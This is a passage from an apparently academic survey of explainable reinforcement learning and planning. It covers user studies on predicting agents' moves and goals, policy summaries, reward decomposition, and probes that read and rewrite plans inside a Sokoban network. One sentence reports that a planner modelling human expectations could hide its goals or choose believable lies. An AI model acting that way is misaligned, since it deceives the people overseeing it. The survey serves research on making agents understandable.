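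In theory, the commander in the experiment should ask for an explanation exactly when the robot's route is not the best one on the commander's map. Participants didn't ask in about 40% of those cases, and they did ask about a third of the time when the route was the best on their map. Some of the unnecessary requests probably came from caution, since participants were told they would lose 400 points for approving an impassable route. Chakraborti and colleagues also point to people's limited planning ability. If people can't reliably find the best route on their own map, a planner that assumes they expect that route will misjudge what surprises them.

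In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026), Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues studied explanations of conflicting goals. Their 131 participants planned a family's afternoon, which was too short for every activity. Cooking dinner and taking the children to a match might both need the evening. The program could identify a smallest set of goals that no plan can satisfy together, or a smallest set to give up to make a plan possible. Sixty-five people chose questions from a menu and read answers built from templates. The other 66 typed questions or picked suggested ones, and language models translated between these participants and the program.

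Each goal had a value, and participants tried to choose the achievable combination with the highest total. Out of a maximum of 27 points, the template group averaged 20.5 and the language-model group 20.8. The difference was not significant, but the language-model group rated the explanations as significantly more helpful. The score doesn't measure prediction, because although choosing goals well requires some sense of which combinations the planner can achieve, participants could also find good combinations by trial and error. The study had no group without explanations because an earlier study had already found that explaining goal conflicts was better than explaining nothing.

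*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) included a group that received no explanations. A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent follows written rules that specify which goals it can pursue, by what means and under what conditions. A program can read the reasons for an action directly from these rules, so the explanations don't depend on a surrogate model that approximates the agent.

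Participants read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. One group received full explanations, another shorter contrastive ones, and a third none. Winikoff analyzed 104 of the 161 responses after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. For both systems, median trust on a five-point scale was half a point higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. Neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people given no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had done the right thing than people given the full one.

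The study measured preferences, trust, self-rated understanding and belief that the system had acted correctly, but not whether the explanations helped people predict what the system would do.

The contrastive format may be worse for prediction, though, because it leaves out reasons that could matter later. In Winikoff's coffee example, an agent uses its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague who has a coffee machine is out of the office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When asked why it used its own card rather than someone else's, the agent gives only two reasons: it has its own card and prefers to use it. Someone who read only that answer would struggle to predict where the agent would go if the kitchen closed.

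### The price of doing what people expect

A robot that does what people expect needs no explanation, but its plan may be much worse. An earlier report on the rescue experiments by Chakraborti and colleagues compares the average cost of three kinds of plan, measured by the robot's own model.

| Plan | Average cost | Corrections to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Best for the robot | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Compromise | 8.5 | 1 |
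| Best on the person's map | 16 | 0 |

Conforming fully to people's expectations nearly tripled the average plan cost. The averages for the three kinds of plan come from 124, 25 and 40 cases respectively, and some maps did not have all three kinds, so differences between the maps may explain part of the gap. The planner that produces the compromise plans weighs a route's extra cost against the length of the explanation it would need. The right balance probably depends on the person, since some participants asked for explanations much more readily than others.

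Conforming can also be dangerous. If the wet-floor robot goes straight because an observer thinks the floor is dry, the observer's prediction comes true, but the robot has a one-in-four chance of falling. Even if it crosses safely, the observer still doesn't know about the water, and will predict wrongly as soon as the robot can't do what they expect. A rescue robot, for example, can't drive through rubble even if its commander's map shows an open corridor.

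Sreedharan and colleagues show that a planner with a detailed model of what people expect can also use it to hide its goals or to work out which lies people would believe. An observer may therefore not understand what a robot is doing even when its behavior matches their expectations.

### Finding out what people believe

Both remedies depend on knowing what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues consider this realistic for rescue teams, who start with the same building plan. Brandão and colleagues think it may be hard for robot motion, because a planner can't easily detect which obstacles or physical limits a user has overlooked. If it is unclear whether the person holds each of ten beliefs, the planner has 1,024 possible models to consider. Sreedharan and colleagues also discuss learning a rough model from people's reactions, or assuming a typical user.

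Correcting people's beliefs cannot remove surprises that come from a difference in skill. Deep Blue's opponents and the commentators on Move 37 were surprised even though they already knew the rules. Sreedharan and colleagues acknowledge that differences in computing ability are a separate source of surprise, but most of their methods assume that people plan perfectly with whatever they believe. The approach therefore works better for searching buildings and household tasks, where people can often plan well once they have the facts, than for games in which the machine is far stronger.

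The methods also need a model made of facts that people can understand, such as whether a corridor is open. MuZero's learned model isn't made of such facts. For agents like this, Sreedharan and colleagues propose asking users for concepts they understand, training classifiers to recognize them, and using those concepts to build a readable approximation of the agent's model. The corrections then describe the approximation rather than the model the agent plans with.

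## Predicting the next action or predicting the goal

In most studies that test people's predictions, participants predict an agent's next action. In 2026, Qian and colleagues still asked their Ms. Pacman participants to predict only a single action, and it was a surrogate's. But a planning agent chooses its next action to earn a total reward that may take hundreds of steps to collect. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* therefore proposes a different test, *goal identification*, in which people see an explanation of an agent's decision and pick the agent's goal from a list.

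An explanation can help people predict a system's next action without helping them predict its goal, or the reverse. Gyevnar and Towers describe a game in which a soldier heads north to defend a villager from a skeleton. Their suggested list of possible goals includes protecting the villager, only killing skeletons, and dying as soon as possible. Walking toward a fight fits all three, so someone could predict the move without knowing the goal. In the wet-floor game, by contrast, everyone may know that the robot wants to reach the dock without knowing which way it will go.

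Identifying the goal is also easier in a study than it would be in practice, because participants choose from a list of candidates that someone supervising an unfamiliar robot would not have.

### Four Ms. Pacman agents with different goals

In Ms. Pacman, the player moves through a maze, eats dots and avoids ghosts. Energy pills turn the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them too. The researchers trained four model-free agents, each with its own rewards.

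| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill and each blue ghost |
| Survive | +0.5 for each time step alive |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each time step alive |

One hundred people recruited online saw a game screen with an explanation and chose among the four goals. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. The first kind was a video of what the agent had done in a similar situation during training. The second was a chart, with a written description, of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps. The third was a saliency map for the next action, and the fourth was a sentence describing that action.

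Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The table also shows how often people said they were confident or very confident, how often those answers were right, and how well people felt they understood the explanation, rated from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of similar behavior | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
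| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Description of next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

With the video, 44 people got at least three of their four answers right, compared with about 5 expected from guessing. With each of the other explanations, at most 9 people did.

The reward charts worked mainly for the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time, compared with an average of about 30% for the other three goals. Losing a life is the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognize it from the sign alone. To tell the others apart, they had to connect the size and timing of the rewards to each goal. An agent rewarded for surviving should have a steady expected reward of 0.5 per step, while one that hunts ghosts should have occasional larger ones. Someone who used only the sign and guessed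 among the remaining goals would have scored 50% overall. Participants scored well below that, so many apparently missed even the sign.

Descriptions of the next action worked best for the agent that tried to survive, whose goal people identified 46.5% of the time. Some of that success came from people's tendency to choose "survive", which they also picked in about a third of the cases where it was wrong. A single move gives little information about a goal, since all four agents sometimes turn left.

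With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. When the agent was trying to lose a life, 37 of 100 answers were that it was trying to eat dots. An agent that runs from ghosts and one that runs into them both have to take account of ghosts, so their maps may highlight the same things.

Only the video let people identify all four goals more accurately than by guessing, with accuracy ranging from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for eating pills and ghosts. It showed a series of moves, so people could see where the agent went and what it did there. They still confused goals that produce similar behavior. For the agent that ate dots, slightly more people chose pills and ghosts than the correct answer.

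### Confidence and accuracy

Participants gave 1,600 answers and were confident or very confident in 859 of them. Only 38% of those were right, compared with 29% of the answers in which people had little confidence. "Confident" doesn't correspond to an exact percentage, so the study can't measure overconfidence precisely. But people who had read a description of the next action were very confident in 48 of their answers, and only 10 of those were right, slightly worse than guessing.

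Confidence predicted accuracy better with the video. Accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. This excludes five "very unconfident" answers, four of which were right.

People's ratings were a poor guide to which explanations worked. They felt they understood the descriptions of the next action almost as well as the videos, although their accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. They rated the reward charts lowest for understanding, ease and confidence, yet the charts came second in accuracy. The researchers also found no correlation between a person's self-rated understanding and their accuracy. Each person's accuracy was scored out of four, which is a noisy measure of individual skill and could hide a weak correlation. This noise matters less when comparing explanations, because there were 400 answers for each.

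According to the goal-identification study, two earlier studies similarly found high confidence alongside poor performance. Both used agents trained on different rewards. In one, people said which of two agents they preferred, and in the other, they judged which rewards mattered most to an agent.

### Is it the future that helps?

The two explanations designed to show an agent's future ranked first and second, and the two that dealt with its next action ranked last. This ranking alone may not justify the conclusion that explanations should show the future.

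The reward charts weaken this conclusion, because they covered 40 future steps and people who saw them still scored close to chance on three of the four goals. The video also differed from the charts by showing actual behavior, so people could infer the goal as they would from any recording of the agent, without learning anything about how it made decisions.

The study had no group without explanations. This matters less than usual because the researchers showed the same 20 screens with explanations of all four agents, so each goal was correct equally often for every screen. People who saw only the screens would have averaged 25% however they guessed. A group that watched ordinary footage of each agent would have been a more useful comparison. If that group had also scored 53%, finding a clip of a similar situation would have added nothing.

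The ranking also depends on what people are asked to predict. If the researchers had asked for the next action, the description would have scored close to 100%, because it contains the answer. The video might have done worse, since the agent's move in a similar situation may differ from its move in the current one.

### Splitting expected reward by time

The reward charts come from a method called temporal reward decomposition. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces it with a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each or fly up to reach a chest worth 4. The coins arrive one at a time and the chest comes at the end. With later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.95 per step, the expected totals are similar, at 3.52 for flying down and 3.26 for flying up, although the two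 futures are very different.

The method makes the agent's network produce a separate forecast for each step:

| Route | Now | 1 step later | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 3.52 |
| Up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.26 | 3.26 |

In general, if R_{t+i} is the reward i steps from now and γ is the discount, then

Q(s, a) = E[R_t] + E[γ R_{t+1}] + … + E[γ^{N−1} R_{t+N−1}] + E[everything later].

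The agent still chooses the action with the highest total. Reward decomposition, which Anderson and colleagues tested, splits the same total by type of reward instead of by time.

The training program compares each forecast with one made a step later. The agent's forecast for five steps ahead should match, after discounting, its forecast for four steps ahead once it has moved. The program has to correct each forecast separately. A network trained only on the total did not learn the correct forecast for each step, presumably because many different sequences add up to the same total.

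Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for three Atari games with little or no loss of performance. In Space Invaders, the chart showed a predicted reward every eight or nine steps. The agent's rewards in this game are 0 or 1, so the expected reward at a step is also the probability of scoring then. This probability was close to 1 for the first two rewards, at steps 6 and 15, but was spread over several steps for each later reward. A person could use such a chart to predict when the agent will score, but not where it will move in the meantime. The researchers did not test this with people.

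Averages can also mislead. If the wet-floor robot considers the straight route, its chart shows an average of −7 points for the first move, but the robot would actually lose either 1 point if it stays upright or 25 if it falls.

### Running a world model forward

If an agent has a world model, a program can show people the model's rollouts. Starting a rollout with a different action shows what would have happened instead.

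A rollout shows events that could really happen, but only one possible sequence of them. If the wet-floor robot displayed three rollouts of the straight route, there would be a 42% chance that none included a fall, and a person might conclude that the route was safe.

What the agent expects may also differ from what will happen. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) compares simulated futures with the future that an agent learned to expect during training, which the method recovers from the experiences behind the agent's values. Like a plan made with a faulty world model, an expected future can be right about the agent's next action. But if a robot wrongly treats a wet square as dry, its expected future leaves out the risk of a fall, and someone who relied on it would misjudge that risk.

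The best controlled test of pictures made by a world model was about diagnosing past failures. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, 70 people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee or make it inefficiently. The researchers had trained each robot in one fixed layout and then removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it from 16 possible combinations.

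Everyone saw a video and four snapshots. The 37 people in the explanation group also saw, next to each snapshot, a picture of what the world would have had to look like for the agent to act correctly. A *reverse world model*, trained on the agent's experience in reverse order, produced these pictures by working backward from a later state and the action that led to it.

| Change to the layout | With pictures | Without |
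|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

All of these differences were statistically significant, and the explanation group took no longer to answer. But both models were trained only on the original layout, so the pictures tended to show the world before the change, and participants could often find the answer by comparing two images. They were also diagnosing a failure they had already watched. The study did not test whether participants could predict where the agent would walk next, though someone who learns where it expects to find the milk probably could.

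### Telling people what is uncertain

Researchers can also ask about events that fall between a single move and an overall goal, such as whether a team of robots will put out a fire before rescuing a victim. Zhang and colleagues asked such questions about the next few steps of a strategy game. Boggess and colleagues asked about teams of agents and used explanations that show which parts of the answer are uncertain.

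The program builds a diagram of each simulated run, with an arrow between two tasks when an agent did one after the other. If no chain of arrows connects tasks B and C, the diagram does not show which came first, so the explanation uses "may", as in "After task C, the agents complete D and E, and they may also complete B."

Twenty-one people answered questions about when a team would do a task, why it would not, and what it would do afterward. They used these explanations for half of the questions and an older kind, which listed only definite conditions, for the other half. They answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations in all three categories, and each average gain was more than twice its standard deviation across people.

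The word "may" is probably not the only reason the newer method did better. The older method explained each agent separately and merged the results, so it left out how the agents worked together and sometimes included irrelevant conditions. The study also had no group without explanations. Stating uncertainty is useful only if the explanation also includes something definite. In a test with four warehouse robots and 19 tasks, the program's answer about when a task would happen contained 153 uncertain conditions and no definite ones.

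In a separate study, 20 people used summaries of a team's behavior to answer questions about which robots could do a task and in what order. They averaged 4.25 correct answers out of 6 with summaries based on the diagrams and 3.1 with an older kind. Although they knew their scores before they rated the summaries, they rated the diagram-based ones significantly higher on only one of seven scales, completeness.

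### A study that could settle the question

None of these experiments asked the same people to predict an agent's next action, a future event and its goal. Gyevnar and Towers note that researchers can test next actions and goals in parallel, and a question about an event would be easy to add. In Ms. Pacman, people could see an explanation of one situation and then answer questions about a new one. They would predict the agent's next move, whether it will eat a ghost within 20 steps, and its goal. One control group would see only the game screens, and another would watch ordinary footage of the agent.

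Researchers should test people on situations where agents with different goals behave differently. If all four agents make the same move in 80% of situations, knowing the goal can improve accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. Researchers would need nearly 400 independent answers to each question in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60%.

If people who learned the goal from an explanation also predicted moves and events better than both control groups, how well people identify the goal would be a good guide to how well they predict in general. If they could name the goal but predicted moves no better, they would be missing something else, such as the skill to work out how a good player would pursue it.

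## How people extend examples of behaviour to new situations

An explanation can cover only a small part of what an agent does. Someone who watches five clips of a Pac-Man agent has to predict what it will do in the rest of the game, and there are at least two ways to do this. They can find the most similar situation in the clips and expect the same action, or they can infer the agent's goal and work out what it would do to reach it.

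Copying the examples requires no knowledge of the agent's goal or of how its environment works, but it gives little guidance in a situation unlike any of them. A person who infers the agent's goal can forecast its behaviour in any situation, if they can plan well enough to see how the agent would pursue the goal there.

### Two forecasts from the same moves

Suppose a robot moves on a grid of five columns and two rows. It starts in the middle of the bottom row, with a green tile in the bottom right corner and a blue tile in the bottom left. A person watches it go right twice and stop on the green tile. The person must then predict its first move on a changed grid.

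| Change to the grid | Copying the move seen nearby | Inferring that it wants the green tile |
|---|---|---|
| The robot starts one square further right | Right | Right |
| The two tiles swap places | Right | Left |
| A crate blocks the square to the robot's right | Right, or no forecast | Up, to go round the crate |

The forecasts are the same on the first grid, so a test made up of such cases couldn't show which method people use. On the other two grids, the person who infers the goal will be right if the robot plans, but the person who copies may be right if the robot acts out of habit.

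Copying also depends on what a person counts as similar. Someone who remembers "it moved toward green" instead of "it moved right from the middle" would predict the swapped grid correctly, but would still expect the robot to head straight for the crate.

### Inverse planning

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose a mathematical account of how people infer goals. It assumes that observers expect others to plan approximately rationally, given what they believe about the world. A planner starts with a goal and works out actions. An observer reverses this by asking which goal would make the observed actions sensible. In symbols, the probability of a goal g after a series of actions is

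P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) × P(a₁ | s₁, g) × P(a₂ | s₂, g) × …,

where P(g) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand and P(a | s, g) is the probability that an agent with goal g takes action a in state s. A common choice for the latter is

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β Q_g(s, a)),

where Q_g is the value of the action to an agent with that goal, and β sets how reliably the agent picks the best one.

Suppose that each move on the grid loses the robot 1 point, β is 1, and the observer initially thinks the green and blue tiles are equally likely to be the goal. If the goal is the green tile, going right first is 2 points better than going left or up, which would lengthen the trip by two moves. The robot would therefore go right with a probability of 79%, compared with 11% if the goal were the blue tile. The observer gives the green tile a probability of 88% after one move to the right and 98% after two. If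 the tiles then swap places, the same formula gives a 77% chance that the robot's first move will be left.

Dragan and Srinivasa's formula for making robot motion legible is a calculation of this kind. Dennett's method for predicting a chess computer only predicts actions, since the observer already knows the goal. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005), by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, presents a model that both infers an agent's goal and predicts what the agent would do in new situations or under new constraints. The model's results fitted adults' numerical predictions in an experiment.

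The calculation can't distinguish between goals that make the same actions equally sensible. A robot that wants to reach the bottom right corner, whatever color the tile there is, would also have gone right twice. If the observer initially considers this goal as likely as each of the other two, it ends up as probable as the goal of reaching the green tile, at just under 50% each. Watching a run with the tiles swapped would help the observer tell these two goals apart, but watching repeats of the same run would not.

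### Choosing which examples to show

A *policy summary* is a small set of examples chosen to show how an agent behaves in general. One way to choose them is by importance. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, describe a program called HIGHLIGHTS, which watches the agent play many games and calculates the importance of each state s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a).

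HIGHLIGHTS measures a state's importance as the gap between the agent's expected future score for its best action and for its worst. It keeps a short list of states and replaces the least important one whenever it finds a more important one. People then see each state in a clip that includes the moments before and after it. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares each new state with the most similar one on the list, so that the summary does not fill up with near-copies of one moment.

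Examples from important states, where a mistake would matter most, are a sensible guide to an agent's competence. A clip of a self-driving car braking for a pedestrian shows more about how good the car is than a clip of it on an empty road. But important states are not necessarily the ones where people need help predicting what the agent will do.

On the wet-floor robot's first move, going left is worth 12 points and going right 10, a gap of 2. At every later step on its route, the alternative is to turn back, which wastes two moves, so the gap is again 2. HIGHLIGHTS therefore scores the one real decision the same as the seven obvious ones. If the robot sometimes starts on the fourth square of the bottom row, just past the wet one, going right from there is worth 18 points and going left 10. That gap of 8 puts the state at the top of the HIGHLIGHTS list, although hardly anyone would expect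 the robot to turn back into the water.

Another way to choose examples is to assume a particular kind of learner and pick the examples from which it could best rebuild the policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, write this as choosing a set T of k examples to maximize

ρ(π̂(T, M), π*),

where π* is the agent's policy, π̂(T, M) is the policy that learner M would infer from the examples, and ρ measures how similar the two are.

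They built summaries for two learners. The copying learner links similar states and spreads the actions in the summary along the links. Its summary grows by one example at a time, each chosen to leave the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere. The goal-inferring learner looks for rewards that would make the agent's behavior optimal. Each time the agent chooses action a over a′, it rules out any set of rewards w that fails the condition

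w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, a′)) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s, a) is the amount of each feature, such as tiles of each color, that the agent will encounter if it takes action a and then follows its policy, with later encounters counting for less. The program searches for the smallest set of runs that rules out everything the full policy would.

Neither method takes account of what a particular viewer already believes. Choudhury, Miura and Zilberstein try to do so in a chapter of *ToM4AI 2025*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Their program keeps an estimate of the viewer's beliefs about the agent's rewards and scores each possible example by

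P(a | s, true rewards) / average of P(a | s, R) over the rewards R that the viewer considers possible.

A high score means the action is typical of the agent but would surprise the viewer. On the grid with the colored tiles, a first move to the right scores 1.76 for a viewer who is undecided between the tiles. After the viewer has seen that move and updated their beliefs, showing it again scores 1.11. In simulations, the method brought the simulated viewer's expectations closer to the agent's policy than the baselines did. The researchers have not yet tested it with people, who may not infer goals the way it assumes.

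### Which method people used

Lage and colleagues tested their two kinds of summary on 147 people recruited online. Each person saw one summary in one of two domains, predicted the agent's action in nine new states, and then described how they had made their predictions.

In the medical domain, a simulation of HIV treatment, the agent read six blood measurements and decided whether to give each of two drugs. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, drugs and measurements so prior knowledge wouldn't help. In the other domain, the agent moved around a nine-by-nine grid of colored tiles, and each color was worth a different number of points.

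The table compares people's accuracy with that of the algorithm each summary was designed for, and with that of the other algorithm.

| Domain and summary | People | Matching algorithm | Other algorithm | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, for copying | 45% | 67% | 33% | 25% |
| Medical, for goal inference | 33% | 78% | 33% | 25% |
| Grid, for copying | 38% | 78% | 22% | 20% |
| Grid, for goal inference | 37% | 100% | 11% | 20% |

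In the medical domain, people did significantly better with the summary designed for copying (p < 0.001), and 78% of them described copying. A typical comment was that they had looked for similar blood test levels in the examples. Only one person described inferring what the treatment was for. This makes sense because the participants didn't know what the drugs do, which they would need to know to plan on the agent's behalf.

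The difference of 12 percentage points is about one more correct answer out of nine. Some of that difference may come from the layout, since the copying summary showed separate states and the other showed short sequences. The researchers used only one summary of each kind per domain, so another pair might have given a larger or smaller difference.

On the grid, the type of summary made no significant difference to accuracy, but accuracy varied widely with how people described their reasoning. The 20 people who described inferring a goal, for example that the agent always headed for a blue square, were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for the 11 who described copying. Most of the other participants' descriptions were too vague to classify. Judging from the averages, these other participants were also right about 27% of the time.

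The groups were small and people sorted themselves into them, so these results don't show that teaching people to infer goals would raise their accuracy from 27% to 66%. Someone who noticed that the agent liked blue would both predict well and mention a goal afterward, while someone who found no pattern might fall back on comparing colors. To separate the effect of the method from differences between people, researchers could randomly assign which method each person is taught.

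People scored well below the matching algorithms in both domains. The comparison favored the algorithms, because the researchers gave them suitable features and chose summaries and test states on which the algorithms did well. Participants had to choose their own features, and sometimes chose badly. Some thought the agent was trying to reach the center of the screen, although the instructions explained that it navigated only by tile color. The same ambiguity arose between the green tile and the right-hand corner. In the medical domain, some people compared the overall shapes of the bar charts instead of the levels of particular measurements.

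Using different features may also have helped people avoid the worst failures. On the grid, the copying algorithm got only 11% right with the summary designed for goal inference, while people averaged 37%.

Every participant in the study saw a summary, but they could have known little about either agent beforehand, so guessing is a reasonable baseline. The summaries improved on guessing by 8 to 20 points, but a person relying on one would still have been wrong more than half the time.

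### Adding explanations of single decisions

A summary shows what an agent does but not why, so researchers have tried combining summaries with local explanations, such as saliency maps. Huber and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and showed 133 people five clips of each agent. The clips were chosen either by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or at random, and shown with or without saliency maps. For this game, the researchers redefined importance as the gap between the best and second-best actions, because some of the game's nine actions do the same thing and an agent may never learn accurate values for those it ignores.

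Participants picked the better player from each pair of agents. Without saliency maps, those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were right 70% of the time, compared with 54% for those who saw random clips (p = 0.014). They were also better at naming the objects that affected each agent's decisions. Saliency maps made no significant difference to either result, and most people didn't mention them when they justified their answers. In pilot tests, some people took a map with many bright areas as a sign that the agent considered more information, when it had actually not yet learned what to look at.

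*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) replaced the saliency maps with reward bars, which split the agent's expected score by type of reward. After screening, the study included 127 participants for a highway driving game and 159 for Pac-Man. Participants compared pairs of rewards, such as driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane, and judged which one the agent prioritised or whether it gave them equal priority.

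This time, the local explanation helped more than the choice of clips. Reward bars significantly improved people's answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS improved them only in Pac-Man, and only for people without reward bars. Combining the two was not significantly better than showing reward bars for randomly chosen states.

The combination of HIGHLIGHTS clips and reward bars did have the highest average in one difficult case, a car whose reward was 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People shown both were right about this car 55% of the time, compared with 44% for reward bars on random states, 26% for HIGHLIGHTS clips alone and 18% for random clips alone. The confidence intervals for the first two groups overlap considerably, so this is only weak evidence that choosing the states carefully helps people who already have reward bars.

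Several differences could explain why one study found little benefit from local explanations and the other found a lot. Reward bars show the values the agent compares when it chooses, while saliency maps don't show whether an effect is good or bad. Septon and colleagues also showed the bars beside still images, which are easier to study than colors flickering over a video. However, this meant that people with and without bars saw the game in different formats.

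The most important difference is probably what participants were asked. When people have to say which reward an agent values most, a bar chart of its expected rewards nearly gives them the answer. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have suited the task too well. Neither study had people predict what the agent would do next. When Anderson and colleagues did, people who saw reward bars did not become more accurate as they saw more examples, so learning an agent's priorities may not be enough to predict its choices.

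### Predicting human and AI players

If people predict an agent's behaviour by planning on its behalf, their predictions should be less accurate when it pursues a familiar goal in an unfamiliar way. *Human control redressed*, the study of spaceship landings, offers some evidence of this. Its 119 participants, all university students, first played 30 rounds, trying to land between two flags. They then watched the first half to three-quarters of each of 40 landing attempts, 20 by an AI and 20 by a human player, and guessed whether each would succeed.

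The two players were equally successful in the recordings the researchers chose, but they flew differently. The human usually steadied the ship above the center and then came down. The AI tended to steer outside the flags, land there and slide along the ground to the middle.

| | AI landings | Human landings |
|---|---|---|
| Successes predicted correctly | 61.6% | 69.8% |
| Failures predicted correctly | 54.2% | 65.9% |

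These figures are for participants who knew which player was flying. Those who weren't told showed a similar gap, which suggests that the style of flying caused it rather than beliefs about AI. About 60% of the landings succeeded, so always answering "success" would have been right about 60% of the time. On average, participants were right about 59% of the time for the AI and 68% for the human. Watching most of an AI landing therefore didn't help them predict the outcome any better than knowing how often the AI succeeded.

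People who landed more often when practising the game were no better at predicting either player, but they thought they were. The average participant landed only about one attempt in ten, however, so the study provides little evidence of how well real experts could predict.

Everyone in this experiment knew the goal, so the hard part was judging whether an unfamiliar method would achieve it. People might have learned from a summary of the AI's earlier landings and their results that a ship sliding in from the side was not in trouble. The experiment did not test this, and participants got no feedback that would have shown it. The experiment also used only one AI and one human player, and an AI that flew like a person might have been as easy to predict as the human.

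### Inferring a rule instead of a goal

People may also explain behavior by a rule, such as "it walks clockwise round the edge", without supposing that the agent wants anything. A rule covers more situations than a list of examples, and an observer can apply it without planning. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes ROTE, a method based on this idea. A language model takes a record of an agent's behavior and writes many short programs that might produce it. ROTE then gives more weight to the programs that best fit the agent's moves so far and uses them to predict its next moves. The calculation resembles inverse planning, except that it infers programs instead of goals.

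The researchers wrote ten scripts for agents in a grid with walls and colored blocks. Some were simple routines, such as patrolling, and others had a goal, such as finding all the green blocks. In one study, people watched 20 steps of a scripted agent's behavior and predicted its next five actions. ROTE's accuracy did not differ significantly from theirs, either for single actions (p = 0.31) or for several in a row (p = 0.17).

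In another study, 25 people predicted the moves of other people who were acting out the scripts. ROTE again matched them on average. It did better on some repetitive routines, such as "move up if possible, otherwise down". The human predictors did much better when the task was to move all the pink blocks to a corner, as one would expect if they infer goals. But they were also much better at predicting a clockwise patrol, a routine with no destination, so they seem able to recognize some rules as well.

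ROTE's programs still worked when the researchers moved an agent to a new grid, though less accurately than on the original. A person who has correctly identified a patrol rule could presumably also predict the agent's moves on a new grid. Relying on a rule is riskier when the agent plans, because the rule can fit every recorded move and still fail when the surroundings change, as a surrogate tree can.

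## Whether learned planners contain plans that can be read

When a rule and a plan fit an agent's past moves equally well, researchers can look for the plan inside the agent. People can read an explicit planner's rollouts directly. Any plan in DRC, the Sokoban network that behaves like a planner, must be encoded in the thousands of numbers that change as the network runs.

Suppose a neural network controls the wet-floor robot, and researchers suspect that the network has selected the detour before the robot first moves. To confirm this, they would first have to recover the detour from the network's internal activity. The recovered information must also be about the robot's future moves. If the network encodes only the wet square, an observer could work out the route from that, but the observer would then be doing the planning. Finally, the information must affect what the robot does, so if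 the researchers overwrite it with the straight route, the robot should go straight.

Researchers look for the information with a *probe*, a small model that learns to read a given fact from a network's internal activity. They test whether the information affects the network's behavior by *intervening*, which means changing the activity while the network runs and observing what it does.

### Arrows on a Sokoban board

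Bush and colleagues did both with a DRC agent that pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The agent has three layers, each of which stores 32 numbers for every square. It updates these numbers in three rounds of computation, called *ticks*, before each move.

The researchers guessed that a plan would consist of facts about single squares, and they tested for two: the side from which the agent will next step onto a square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off that square. Each fact has five possible values, which are up, down, left, right and never. The correct values depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers filled them in after it finished each level.

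For each value k, the probe computes

score_k = w_k · g,

where g stands for the 32 numbers at the square and w_k for 32 weights that the probe learns from examples. It then picks the value with the highest score. Five values need only 160 weights, which leaves the probe little room to work out a plan of its own. The researchers also trained probes on the board itself, to see how much of the future a probe could predict without access to the network.

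The right answer on most squares is "never", which makes plain accuracy misleading, so Bush and colleagues scored each of the five values separately and averaged the scores. If 90% of squares were "never", a probe that always gave that answer would be 90% accurate but would score only 0.19 out of 1. In all three layers, the probes that used the network's activity scored far higher than those that used the board.

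The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. Several paths grow at once from tick to tick, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. This resembles *bidirectional search*, which reduces work by starting at both ends. If every step offered three choices, searching eight steps from one end would cover 6,561 sequences, while searching four steps from each end would cover 162 in total.

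In some levels, the arrows first trace a short route that doesn't work and then switch to a longer one. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans. This is their least certain finding because it rests on looking through individual levels. They have firmer evidence that the plans improve with time. In 1,000 episodes, they made the agent stand still for its first five steps. The probes' scores rose over the 15 extra ticks this gave it. Someone who read the plan too early would therefore predict the agent's behavior less accurately.

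### Rewriting the plan

The probe's weights can also be used to change the plan. Adding w_k to the numbers at a square pushes the network toward the value k there. Bush and colleagues built levels in which either the agent or a box could reach the same result by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the weights for "never" at squares along the short route and, at the start of the long route, the weights for the direction that leads into it. They counted a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with random weights for comparison.

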